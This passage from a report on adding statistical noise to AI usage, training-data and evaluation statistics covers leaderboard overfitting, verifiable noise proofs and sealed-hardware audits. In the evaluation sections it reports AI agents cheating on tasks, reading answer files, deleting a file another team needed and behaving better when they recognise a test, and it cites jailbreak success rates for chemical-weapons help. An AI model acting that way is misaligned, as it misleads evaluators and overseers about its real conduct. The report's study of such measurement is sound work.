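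Noise could also help with statistics about small specialist datasets. For example, a developer might train a model on 5,000 patients' records and want to publish how many had each disease. Exact counts for rare diseases could expose individual patients, much as exact census tables exposed people in small blocks.

To answer a question about one work or one person, either the developer or an inspector whom both sides trust must search the corpus. The answer doesn't have to be public. Someone whose posts about an illness are in the data may want to know this without anyone else finding out, so a private reply would serve them better than any published figure. A search can miss translations and paraphrases, but unlike a noisy statistic, it can show that the corpus contained an exact copy of a novel.

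## Would noise help in publishing evaluation results?

Developers, government institutes and private companies test AI models and publish the results, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or the share of runs in which it breaks a rule. Buyers and regulators use these scores to judge what a model can do and whether it is safe. Testers often want to keep parts of their tests confidential, and whether adding noise to the results can help depends on what they are protecting.

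Some tests contain data about people. A hospital might test a diagnostic model on 1,000 patients' records and report how many cases of a disease the model identified. Exact totals could expose a patient just as the firm's health-claim totals exposed Ana. Differential privacy works here too, with each patient as the unit of privacy.

The publisher of a held-out test keeps its questions secret so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. If the unit of privacy is one question, differential privacy limits how much the published scores reveal about any single question, including its correct answer.

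Publishers may also want to hide dangerous or commercially valuable details, such as a trick that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. Differential privacy can't help with this, because it is designed to leave general facts visible, and whether a trick works is a general fact about the model. The success rate of such tricks can also be sensitive. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, puts the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons will succeed at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker could use these figures to pick a model. Enough noise to hide the difference from attackers would also hide it from regulators, so a publisher who considers the figures too dangerous should give a range or withhold them.

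### One score or two hundred

Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 secret questions correctly. The questions are a sample of all those the publisher could have asked, so the score of 85% has a sampling error. In 95% of samples this error is at most

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points in either direction. Laplace noise that protects each question at ε = 1 usually shifts the count by no more than 3, or 0.3 percentage points. The two errors are independent, so together they are barely larger than the sampling error alone.

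However, publishers rarely release a single score. If they test 40 models at five settings each, they have 200 results that all depend on the same questions. A total budget of ε = 1 then leaves only 0.005 for each result.

| Results sharing ε = 1 | ε for each result | Error from noise in 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | within 0.3 points |
| 7 | 0.14 | within 2.1 points |
| 50 | 0.02 | within 15 points |
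| 200 | 0.005 | within 60 points |

With about seven results, the noise is as large as the sampling error. With 200, the noise has a scale of 20 percentage points, so a model that scored 85% could appear to have scored 25%. Gaussian noise and tighter accounting, with δ at 1/100,000, would reduce the usual error for 200 results to about 10 points, still more than four times the sampling error.

A larger test would help more. With 100,000 questions, the Laplace noise in each of the 200 results would usually be 0.6 points or less. But difficult questions are expensive to write, and many AI tests have only a few hundred.

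The publisher of a secret test would also usually gain little from this noise, because a reader can learn almost nothing about the wording of any question from a score of 85%. The questions stay secret mainly because the publisher controls who can see the file. Exact scores become a risk when somebody can submit many sets of answers and compare the results.

### Rare failures

Safety tests often look for uncommon but serious behaviour. Suppose a model deletes a user's files in three of 500 runs, or 0.6%. At ε = 1 for each run, the publisher could easily report no failures or six. Sampling error is also large, since three failures in 500 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.7%. But the exact count proves that the model can delete files, which a noisy count can't do.

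Differential privacy requires enough noise to make one failure hard to distinguish from none, although that difference may be what a safety team most needs to know. The runs in a safety test are usually simulated, so no person's privacy depends on hiding them.

Gray Swan's cheating test shows how much accuracy published results could lose if noise were added. It measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and each model's score is the average of its cheating rates in 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

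Gray Swan keeps its test material private so it stays out of training data, which makes the scenario the natural unit of privacy. Each scenario makes up one twenty-fifth of a model's average score, so replacing one can change that average by up to 4 percentage points. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise would need a scale of 4 points, and 95% of draws would fall within about 12 points of zero. The table assumes the publisher sets negative rates to zero.

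| Model | Exact cheating rate | Usual range after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0% to 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0% to 16% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0% to 20% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 7% to 31% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 39% to 63% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 51% to 75% |

Readers could still tell that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra, but the noise would hide most of the differences among the better models. Gemini 4 Neon would appear to cheat less than GPT-6.2 Astra about 16% of the time. These ranges are also calculated as if each score were released separately. The test covers 20 models, and if all their scores shared ε = 1, the noise scale would be 80 points and the table would be meaningless.

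The exact rates are uncertain too, because 25 scenarios are a small sample of the situations in which an agent could cheat. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. A gap of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Gray Swan could narrow this interval by adding scenarios, whereas noise would widen it.

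Faisal adds that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment. With 25 scenarios in 11 environments, many of these figures must describe only one, two or three scenarios. They are like census tables for tiny blocks, and differential privacy would make them useless. But they show how a model behaved in a type of situation without revealing the text of the test, so Gray Swan can publish exact figures and still keep the scenarios secret.

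### Can auditors use noisy tables?

Noise works much better when an evaluation involves thousands of people and a few simple counts. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested this in *Access Denied* for audits of whether an algorithm treats racial groups differently. An organisation may be willing to share a *confusion matrix* for each group, which is a table of the algorithm's correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only tables like these when it investigated an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and its findings later served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

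The team simulated audits with two real datasets, one covering about 26,000 people released on parole in Georgia and the other about 222,000 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained a model on 70% of each dataset. The Georgia model predicted who would reoffend within three years, and the New York model predicted who had public health insurance. They used the remaining records to measure racial disparities, first from exact tables and then from tables with Laplace noise, at values of ε from 0.01 to 10. They repeated this over 100 random splits of the data.

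The noisy tables usually led to the same conclusion as the exact ones. They were reliable at ε = 0.05, which is very strong protection, when the audit included more than 5,000 people. With 1,000 people, ε had to be about 0.5 for the tables to be reliable.

The same amount of noise distorts an audit's results less when the audit covers more people. Suppose an audit covers 500 Black and 500 white people and compares the share of each group that the algorithm labels as likely to reoffend. Each person appears in only one cell of the tables, so every cell can use the full privacy budget. At ε = 0.5, the noise usually changes the gap between the groups by no more than about 2 percentage points. At ε = 0.05, it could change the gap by 22 points, enough to hide serious discrimination or create a false appearance of it. With 2,500 people in each group, the noise at ε = 0.05 usually changes the gap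 by no more than about 4 points.

Small samples could mislead an audit even without noise. In one test the true gap was 7 points, with Black people more likely to be labelled as future offenders. When Zaccour and colleagues gave the auditor exact records for only 1,000 people, more than 10% of the samples suggested that the algorithm disadvantaged white people, and with 500 people a quarter of them did. An organisation that wants to protect privacy may therefore do less harm to an audit by adding modest noise to tables for everyone than by sharing exact records for a few.

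The results are encouraging for hospitals, banks and public agencies that evaluate AI on people's records, but they apply to a single release of a few tables. An auditor who also wanted separate figures for age, disability and region would have to divide the privacy budget among them or accept weaker protection, and some groups would be small. The simulations also assumed that the organisation prepared the tables honestly, without leaving out its worst cases.

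### How noise can keep a test valid

In the cases discussed so far, noise only makes scores less accurate, but it can make them more accurate when developers use the same secret test many times. A developer who tries hundreds of versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best will partly be selecting for versions that happen to suit those questions. This is called overfitting to the test, and it raises the score even though the model may be no better at answering new questions.

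Differential privacy limits overfitting because it limits how much the published scores depend on any one question. A developer who sees only these scores cannot learn enough about individual questions to tune a model to them. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) established this connection. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues turned it into a practical method, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The holdout is the secret test data, and the developer can freely use separate training data of the same kind.

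The main version of the method, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The developer submits a model, and the test's operator measures its accuracy on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, the operator returns the training accuracy. The threshold might be one percentage point, and the operator adds noise to it.
3. If the figures differ by more, the operator returns the holdout accuracy with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed allowance.
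4. When the allowance runs out, the operator stops answering.

For example, if a model has 91% accuracy on the training data and 90.8% on the holdout, the developer would usually get the answer 91% and learn only that the two figures are close. A model with 97% on the training data and 88% on the holdout has probably memorised its training data, and the developer would get an answer of about 88%.

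The method saves its budget for the cases where the holdout contradicts the training data. If the allowance is B, the noise has scale σ and the holdout has n records, then the whole process satisfies differential privacy with

ε = 2B / (σn)

With an allowance of 10, noise of one percentage point (σ = 0.01) and a holdout of 10,000 records, ε is 0.2 no matter how many models the developer submits. The number of submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them draw on the allowance.

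The proven guarantee requires much more data than this example suggests. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that all answers to 1,000 submissions are within 5 percentage points of the truth, with an allowance of 10. The constants in the main theorem of Dwork and colleagues would require a holdout of about 69 million records. The theorem covers the worst case, and the method could work well with far fewer. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derived a different error bound, but with a one-point threshold, that bound cannot guarantee errors below about 4.5 points at 95% confidence, even with an enormous holdout.

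Tests for today's AI models also rarely come with a matching set of training data. The theorem allows other estimates in place of training data, so a developer could submit a predicted score and the operator could check whether it was close. But with only a few hundred secret questions, the formal guarantee would be of little use.

### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions face a similar problem. On platforms such as Kaggle, teams submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how a team could climb such a leaderboard without solving the task.

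Suppose the test has 4,000 secret questions with yes-or-no answers. The team submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and keeps the roughly 500 that score at least 50%. Each of these sets matches the correct answers slightly more often than chance. The team then answers each question by majority vote among the sets it kept, which combines their small advantages. It should score about 61% on those 4,000 questions, but it would still score 50% on new ones.

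Rounding the scores slightly does not stop this attack, since the team only needs to know which guesses did better than half. The Ladder stops it by withholding small improvements. It compares the score of each new submission with the team's best so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard displays it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the old score stays. With a margin of one point, a team at 80% that submits a model scoring 80.6% would still see 80%, and a model scoring 81.4% would raise its displayed score to 81%. The team would therefore learn nothing useful from most random guesses.

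With exact scores, the error that the attack can cause grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 to 1,000 submissions can make it ten times as large. On the same test of 4,000 questions, the error limit that Blum and Hardt proved for the Ladder would grow by only about 13%. They also designed a version that sets the margin automatically from the standard error of the difference between a team's new and previous best submissions. This version resisted the attack in their simulations, though they acknowledge that its significance test is a rule of thumb.

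They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the few differences near the top were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does no harm when everyone behaves well, but not that overfitting is common in real competitions or that the Ladder fixes it there.

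The Ladder uses no random noise, and it is not differentially private, because a single question can push a score over the margin. It protects the test by rounding and withholding, the methods the Commerce Department preferred for federal statistics. On a leaderboard, these methods can serve the same purpose as noise in Thresholdout.

A team can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so the test could need to be ten times as large if a team opens ten accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version of the Ladder that compares each submission with the scores at every rank, regardless of who sent it.

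The Ladder is also a poor way to publish safety results. It reports only each team's best score so far, so if a company's new model were less safe than its previous one, the leaderboard would still show the older, better score. A safety regulator needs a score for every model, including those that score worse than their predecessors.

### What readers have distrusted

Noise, or a rule like the Ladder, can reduce the score inflation that occurs when developers tune their models to a secret test by using its scores as feedback. The main disputes about AI evaluations have had other causes.

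*Selective reporting.* Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to vote between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended testing before release.

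Adding noise would make this problem worse, because a company that picks the highest of many scores benefits from anything that spreads them out. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about 2 points too high on average. Noise with the same standard deviation would raise this to about 2.8 points. Requiring companies to disclose every version they tested would address the problem directly.

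In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved about 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and solutions.

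Readers could doubt the score without proof that OpenAI had broken this agreement. Noise could not have reassured them, because differential privacy limits what the published scores reveal, and OpenAI already had the problems. A cryptographic proof that Epoch AI had calculated the score correctly would not have settled the matter either. Readers needed prompt disclosure and a result on problems that OpenAI had never seen.

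Noise could even hinder such a check. Suppose a developer has never seen 50 of a test's problems, and its model solves 25% of them. The sampling error is already about 12 points. Protecting each problem at ε = 1 would add noise of up to 6 points in 95% of draws, making it harder to tell whether the model does worse on these problems than on ones the developer has seen.

*Contamination and cheating.* A model may have seen the answers during training, or it may find them during the test. NIST (2025) calls it solution contamination when an agent uses information that the evaluator did not intend it to have, such as a published solution found on the web. NIST points out that the test may then no longer measure what its designers think it does, and that comparisons become unfair to models that follow the intended rules.

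The resulting errors can be far larger than any reasonable amount of noise. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, describes tests of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching for published solutions and reading answer files from the test's infrastructure. Explicit instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

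A reader who saw only the pass rate would overestimate the models' ability by about 15 percentage points. Describing the noise precisely would not correct this, and neither would more runs. Somebody has to examine what the models did, as Kouremetis did for all 1,518 attempts.

Deciding what counts as cheating also introduces errors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to review each run and treats the rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss cases. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the institute found attempted cheating in 12.6% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% of runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the reviewer missed a fifth of all cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be nearly 16%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, which come from ordinary tasks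 and different models.

Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models can often recognise evaluations, so a model might behave better during a test than it does with real users. Suppose a model would break a rule in 5% of ordinary runs, but it recognises 80% of test runs and always follows the rule in those. Evaluators would measure a failure rate of about 1%, however many times they repeated the test. Adding noise to the results wouldn't correct this error, because it would leave the average unchanged. To find the missing failures, evaluators need tests that look more like real use, or evidence from real use itself.

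## Can outsiders check a protected statistic without seeing the data?

Readers of a protected statistic see the figure and a description of how the publisher produced it. They can't see the records or the noise, so they have to trust the publisher on four separate claims. When the firm reports that 40 employees claimed for depression treatment, any of the four could be false.

| Claim | How it could fail |
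|---|---|
| The data were complete | The firm leaves out everyone at one site |
| The calculation was the stated one | The firm counts all mental health claims, not just those for depression |
| The noise was honest | The firm subtracts 6 because it wants a lower total |
| The result is accurate enough | An error of 6 is fine for setting a budget, but hides a rise from 39 to 40 |

Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, similarly distinguish between authentic data, correct calculation and correct random sampling. Cryptography can help with all three, but it can't show whether a figure is accurate enough, because that depends on how the figure will be used.

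Readers can't detect dishonest noise by studying the figures. At ε = 0.5, honest noise would lower the total by 6 or more about 2.5% of the time, so a firm that deliberately lowered it by 6 could blame chance. The software may also be at fault. Sun and He report a 2026 method for altering differential privacy software so that it leaks far more than its stated ε allows, which no practical outside test could detect.

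### How a publisher can prove that its noise was honest

Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, designed a method for counts that combines secret coin tosses with public ones. It relies on *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes. A publisher who commits to a number cannot change it later, and nobody else can read it. To commit to a number x, the publisher picks a random key r and calculates

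C(x, r) = g^x × h^r

where g and h are public values and the arithmetic is done modulo a very large prime. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, since g^x × g^y = g^(x+y). An outsider can therefore check a total without opening any of the envelopes.

For the firm's count, the method would work like this:

1. The firm publishes a commitment for every employee, containing 1 if the person claimed and 0 if not.
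2. It chooses a list of secret coins, each 0 or 1, and commits to them. For each coin it gives a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces an outsider that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the envelope contains a 0 or a 1.
3. The firm and an outside verifier toss an equal number of public coins. For each toss, both commit to a random number before either reveals one, and the sum of the two numbers decides the result. Neither side can steer it.
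4. Wherever a public coin shows 1, the firm turns over the matching secret coin.
5. The firm counts the secret coins that now show 1, adds this to the true count, and publishes the total with a combined key.
6. The verifier adjusts the commitments for the coins that the firm turned over, multiplies all the commitments together, and checks that the product matches the published total and key.

Suppose the true count is 40 and the firm uses 100 coins, 53 of which end up showing 1. The firm adds the 53 to the count and publishes 93. Readers subtract the 50 expected by chance and get 43. The noise has a standard deviation of 5. Even if the firm had set every secret coin to 1, the public coins would have turned over about half of them at random. The verifier knows which coins the firm turned over but not what they showed before, so it can't work out the noise.

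A firm that disliked the noise added to its count could still stop before publishing and ask to start again. By making 20 attempts and keeping the highest result, it could raise the published count by about 9 on average. The verifier takes part in every attempt, so it would notice, but this protects readers only if the verifier reports the abandoned attempts.

The firm needs to add noise even if it provides a proof. A zero-knowledge proof that its exact monthly totals were correct would reveal none of the records, but Ana's colleague could still compare the totals.

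In Biswas and Cormode's test, one count over a million records needed 262,144 secret coins and about 19 seconds of computing, excluding the time to send messages. That many coins produce noise with a standard deviation of 256, which hardly matters for a count in the hundreds of thousands. Stronger privacy means a smaller ε, and the number of coins grows with 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the computing.

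Sun and He reduced this work by building the noise from binary digits. Their method draws two random whole numbers and subtracts one from the other, which gives a whole-number version of Laplace noise. At ε = 0.5, the ones digit of each number has about a 38% chance of being 1, the twos digit 27%, the fours digit 12% and the eights digit 2%. A few biased coin flips therefore replace thousands of fair ones. The server could produce its proof 50 to about 4 million times faster than with the older method, with the largest gains when ε was small.

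The faster method covers counts and similar sums. Sun and He describe the discrete Gaussian, the noise used in the 2020 Census system, as a remaining challenge, because the usual ways of generating it take an unpredictable number of steps and proof systems need a fixed number. All such proofs depend on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. Biswas and Cormode showed that no method of this kind can withstand both a publisher and a verifier with unlimited computing power.

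### When the proof is valid and the data are incomplete

Suppose the firm enters 0 for ten employees who did claim. The count comes to 30 instead of the true 40, the firm adds the noise correctly, and the verifier's check still succeeds. When a single publisher holds all the records, it decides which ones to include, and the proof covers only those.

Facebook could likewise have produced a valid proof for the figures that left out half of its US users, and the proof would have given researchers another reason to trust those figures.

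The people in the data can help detect some missing entries. If the firm gave each employee the key to their own commitment, Ana could check that hers contained a 1. Checks like this would quickly expose a large omission. If a company left out half of its users and 20 randomly chosen users looked for their entries, the chance that all 20 would find them is about one in a million. If it left out 1%, the chance would be about 82%, and about 300 users would have to check for a 95% chance of finding an omission. These checks would not expose invented users, and few people might bother to make them.

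Biswas and Cormode also describe a version with several servers, in which people publish their own commitments. Each person's device splits an answer into random-looking parts, for instance turning 1 into 700 and −699, and sends one part to each server. No single server can read the answer. If a server drops somebody's valid answer, the final check fails. Mozilla has used a related system called Prio, in which a dishonest server could exclude a person without anyone noticing. The extra protection makes checking each person's answer roughly ten times slower. It also adds noise, because every server has to add enough to protect people even if the others add none.

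This arrangement works for short answers that a phone or browser can send. It is harder to apply to chatbot conversations, because the company needs to read them to reply and a language model has to classify them.

Signatures from a trusted third party can show that individual records are genuine. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir, 2022) discusses a poll that takes people's ages from digitally signed identity cards. The publisher could not invent respondents, because each one would need a signed card, but no one could tell from the signatures whether it had ignored some of the people who answered.

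*ZKPROV* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs of which datasets a language model was trained on. A developer might use one to show that it trained on a licensed archive. A novelist worried about unlicensed use of her books would also want to know that the developer used nothing else. That is much harder to prove, because the developer could have trained on files it never mentioned.

Readers also need to check which calculation a proof covers. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) tested a system that lets people ask in ordinary language for proofs of statistical analyses. If the system's language model picks the wrong type of proof, it can produce a valid proof of the wrong statistical test, which will pass the standard check. The full system completed 93% of its tasks with one open model, so errors of some kind remained.

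### Proving a model's score

A developer can use similar methods to prove a test score without releasing its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the weights, runs the model on a public test, and proves that a model with this fingerprint gave the answers. A customer could later ask for proof that a particular reply came from the same model. This guards against a company advertising one model and serving a cheaper one, and occasional random challenges would take much less computation than proving every reply.

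The team demonstrated this on small models, including one modelled on GPT-2, an OpenAI system from 2019. Each word fragment a language model writes needs its own proof, so proving a long answer takes a lot of computation. A developer could also choose a test that its model does well on, or tune the model to the questions beforehand.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tuning problem by having the auditor choose the questions only after the developer can no longer change the model. The auditor first decides what to measure, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer runs the committed model on them and proves the score.

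They estimate that a proof for one passage of 512 word fragments takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check each proof in under half a second. At the rate for the largest model, a test of 1,000 passages would take about 36 hours on one graphics processor. At the same rate, proving the classifications behind OpenAI's Signals would take about 150 days on one processor, or a day and a half on 100, if each of the 100,000 sampled messages fitted into one passage and needed a single pass through the model.

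These figures are optimistic. Liang and colleagues timed the components separately on artificial inputs and added up the results, rather than timing a complete proof. Their method scores a model on a fixed text, whereas an agent in a safety test may write thousands of word fragments and use outside tools. The October estimates also stop at models with 13 billion weights, and the leading models are probably much larger. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) describes proofs as computationally impractical for models with tens of billions of weights.

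The method also requires the auditor to send the questions to the developer, so a secret test is no longer secret after one use. The proof covers one score on one set of questions, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating it as a broader guarantee of safety.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot look into. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this to keep both the model and the test secret. The processor signs a statement of which software it is running. The developer and the auditor check the statement, then send in the model and the test in encrypted form. The hardware runs the test, releases a single overall score, and signs a record linking the score to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the marking program. Anyone can look up this record in a public log.

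A publisher could run a noise-adding program in the same way, which would support its claims about the calculation and the noise. But the hardware would still accept any data the publisher loaded.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three tests.

| | Sealed hardware | Ordinary graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
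| Cost of 100,000 word fragments | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Word fragments per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The sealed version cost about 48 times as much, mostly because it ran on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of as little as five times with graphics processors that have their own sealed areas. Accuracy was lower because the team had to compress the model to fit it into the available memory, so the score describes the compressed version, not the one customers would normally use.

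Readers also have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken into sealed areas before. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make a false score harder to produce, but it would also make a leak more likely, since one broken system is enough to expose the model and the questions.

None of these experiments checked a figure that a leading AI developer had published about its own users or models. They show that parts of the problem can be solved with moderate resources, but they don't yet show that a large company could use the methods routinely.

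### Letting somebody else see the data

Statistical agencies have older ways to let outsiders check their work, and AI companies could copy them. These methods all rely on people or institutions rather than the mathematics behind cryptographic methods.

| Method | Complete data | Stated calculation | Honest noise | Accurate enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure research centre | Partly | Yes | If the centre holds the exact and noisy figures | Yes, for approved projects |
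| Validation server | No | Partly | No | Yes, for the analysis it reruns |
| Independent auditor | If the auditor can inspect the original systems | Yes | Yes, with full access | Partly |
| Evaluator who holds the test | Yes, for the test results | Yes | Usually no noise to check | Partly |

In a *secure research centre*, approved researchers work with confidential records under supervision, and staff check the results before releasing them. The researchers can look for things that a table would never show, such as a group of users with no records. They can't detect data that the publisher removed without trace before loading the files. Everyone else has to trust the researchers, though several independent teams would be more convincing than one.

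A *validation server* lets people use confidential data without seeing them. A researcher develops an analysis program on artificial or noisy records, then sends it to the agency, which runs it on the real records and returns a protected result. The Census Bureau has done this for a file of artificial records based on its survey of household incomes. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, has worked with the US tax authority on a prototype that would automate the process for tax records.

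Rerunning an analysis on the exact data is the most direct way to find out whether noise has spoiled it. A researcher who found a weak relationship in Facebook's noisy data could have asked the company to run the same analysis on the exact counts. If the relationship was twice as strong in those counts, the noise had weakened it. The rerun would not have revealed the missing users, because both sets of figures left them out. Anthropic's 2026 pilot, in which outside groups wrote questions for the company to run on private conversations, worked similarly and also depended on the company's files.

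Each answer from a validation server also releases information about the confidential data, so the operator has to add noise, refuse some requests or limit their number. Simple questions reduce how much each answer reveals. For example, a state could ask whether all its districts are within 5% of equal population, and a slightly noisy yes-or-no answer would disclose far less than a table of corrected counts.

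An *independent auditor* can check the most, but only with enough access. Zaccour and colleagues point out that organisations mostly grant access on their own terms, and that a company could share poor data to appear cooperative while hiding unfair results. They also describe how companies have opposed audits done without inside access. When the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, the tool's maker and some academics disputed its methods. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, abandoned a study of Instagram under pressure from the company. Better access would remove the objection that the auditor had the wrong data, though some disputes about method could remain.

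Evaluators who write and keep their own tests depend less on the developer. They know which questions they asked and can count every failure, so the developer can't leave out bad results. But if they send the questions to the developer's servers, the developer could store them or provide a model specially prepared for the test. Sealed hardware would prevent the developer from storing the questions. It could also expose a specially prepared model, if customers could check that they were using the version that was tested.

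### Publishing the errors and the method

A publisher can help readers judge the accuracy of each figure, without giving them the underlying data, by stating its likely error. Suppose a grant is open to towns with at least 5,000 people, and the noise added to each town's count follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30. If a town's published population is 5,060, there is about a 98% chance that its count before noise was added was at least 5,000. At 5,020, the chance is about 75%. Whether a published count is accurate enough to decide a town's application therefore depends partly on how close it is to the threshold.

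Statements about a statistic's accuracy are most useful when they include every large source of error. For OpenAI's Signals, outsiders can estimate the noise and the sampling error from the published method. But somebody has to read a sample of the messages to find out how often the language model put them in the wrong category.

NIST's guidelines on differential privacy, SP 800-226, help readers judge a publisher's privacy claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted guidelines for evaluating differential privacy*, the final version of March 2025 is meant for government, industry, universities and civil society. The guidelines arrange the questions to ask in a pyramid, with the value of ε and the unit of privacy at the top. These mean little unless the levels below are sound, including the software, the security of the original records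 and the trustworthiness of whoever holds them. Buyers and regulators can use the guidelines to decide what to ask for, but NIST does not certify that a publisher has followed them.

Readers also need a way to compare a publisher's choices with those of other publishers. In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed an "Epsilon Registry", a public record of how organisations use differential privacy. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) took up the idea in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, a draft for NIST, and found that engineers were choosing settings by copying scattered examples from company blogs and shared spreadsheets. A registry would let a regulator ask why one company gives weaker protection than others that publish similar data.

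In 2025, OpenDP, an open-source software project based at Harvard University, announced a working version of the registry in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*. The entries cover details such as the privacy-loss budget, the unit of privacy and whether a central publisher adds the noise. NIST proposed to host the registry itself, and its February 2026 slides, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, gave August as the approximate launch date. The NIST draft was still under revision in March, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

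Participation in the registry is voluntary, and its editors check that each entry is complete but don't assess the quality of the system it describes. An accurate entry could therefore describe a weak guarantee, but readers could still see the weakness, such as a unit of privacy smaller than a person.

The registry would be less helpful to someone who wanted to know their total exposure. Küchler and colleagues give the example of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and publishes noisy statistics about readers and editors. The two sets of figures use different definitions of a user, cover different periods and group countries differently. Each guarantee makes sense alone, but somebody who both reads and edits Wikipedia can't add the two values of ε to find their total exposure.

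## Would readers of AI statistics react as census users did?

The census dispute combined four conditions that could explain the distrust. Users relied on a familiar series of figures that many believed to be exact. The Census Bureau deliberately altered the figures and told users so. Users had no practical way to check the new figures, and small differences had large consequences. If these conditions do explain the distrust, readers should also distrust noisy statistics about AI wherever the same conditions hold.

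All four were present in the census case, so we cannot tell from it which of them mattered. The Bureau's OnTheMap tool and Facebook's link data help a little, because neither replaced an exact version. There was no reported backlash against OnTheMap, and the missing users damaged researchers' trust in Facebook's data more than the noise did. Both cases suggest that people react worst when they lose something they thought they had. But these are only two cases, and they differ from the census in other ways too.

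### Do the four conditions hold?

| Condition | Usage statistics | Training-data statistics | Evaluation results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar series that readers thought exact | No | No | Partly |
| A deliberate change that readers can see | Not so far | Not so far | Only if an established test adds noise |
| No usable check | Mostly true | Mostly true | Partly true |
| Small differences matter | Rarely | Rarely, for totals | Often |

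The US census was familiar to its users, having been held every decade since 1790. Most AI statistics have no such history. OpenAI's Signals began in February 2026 and has included noise from the start, and developers have published hardly any figures about their training data.

Evaluation scores are closer to census figures, because developers announce them to a tenth of a percentage point and leaderboards rank models by them. Suppose one model answers 853 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 849, and on 100 of the questions only one of the two is right. If the real gap between them is 0.4 points, a fresh set of similar questions would reverse their order about a third of the time. Adding Laplace noise at ε = 1 to each of the original scores would reverse it about 3% of the time. A reader who had treated the ranking as exact might still blame the noise for making it unreliable,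 much as census users objected to noise in figures that already contained other errors.

Readers of Signals have never seen its figures without noise, so they have no exact figures to compare them with. Gray Swan publishes exact cheating rates. If it began adding noise, regular readers would notice the change and could compare the new results with the old ones.

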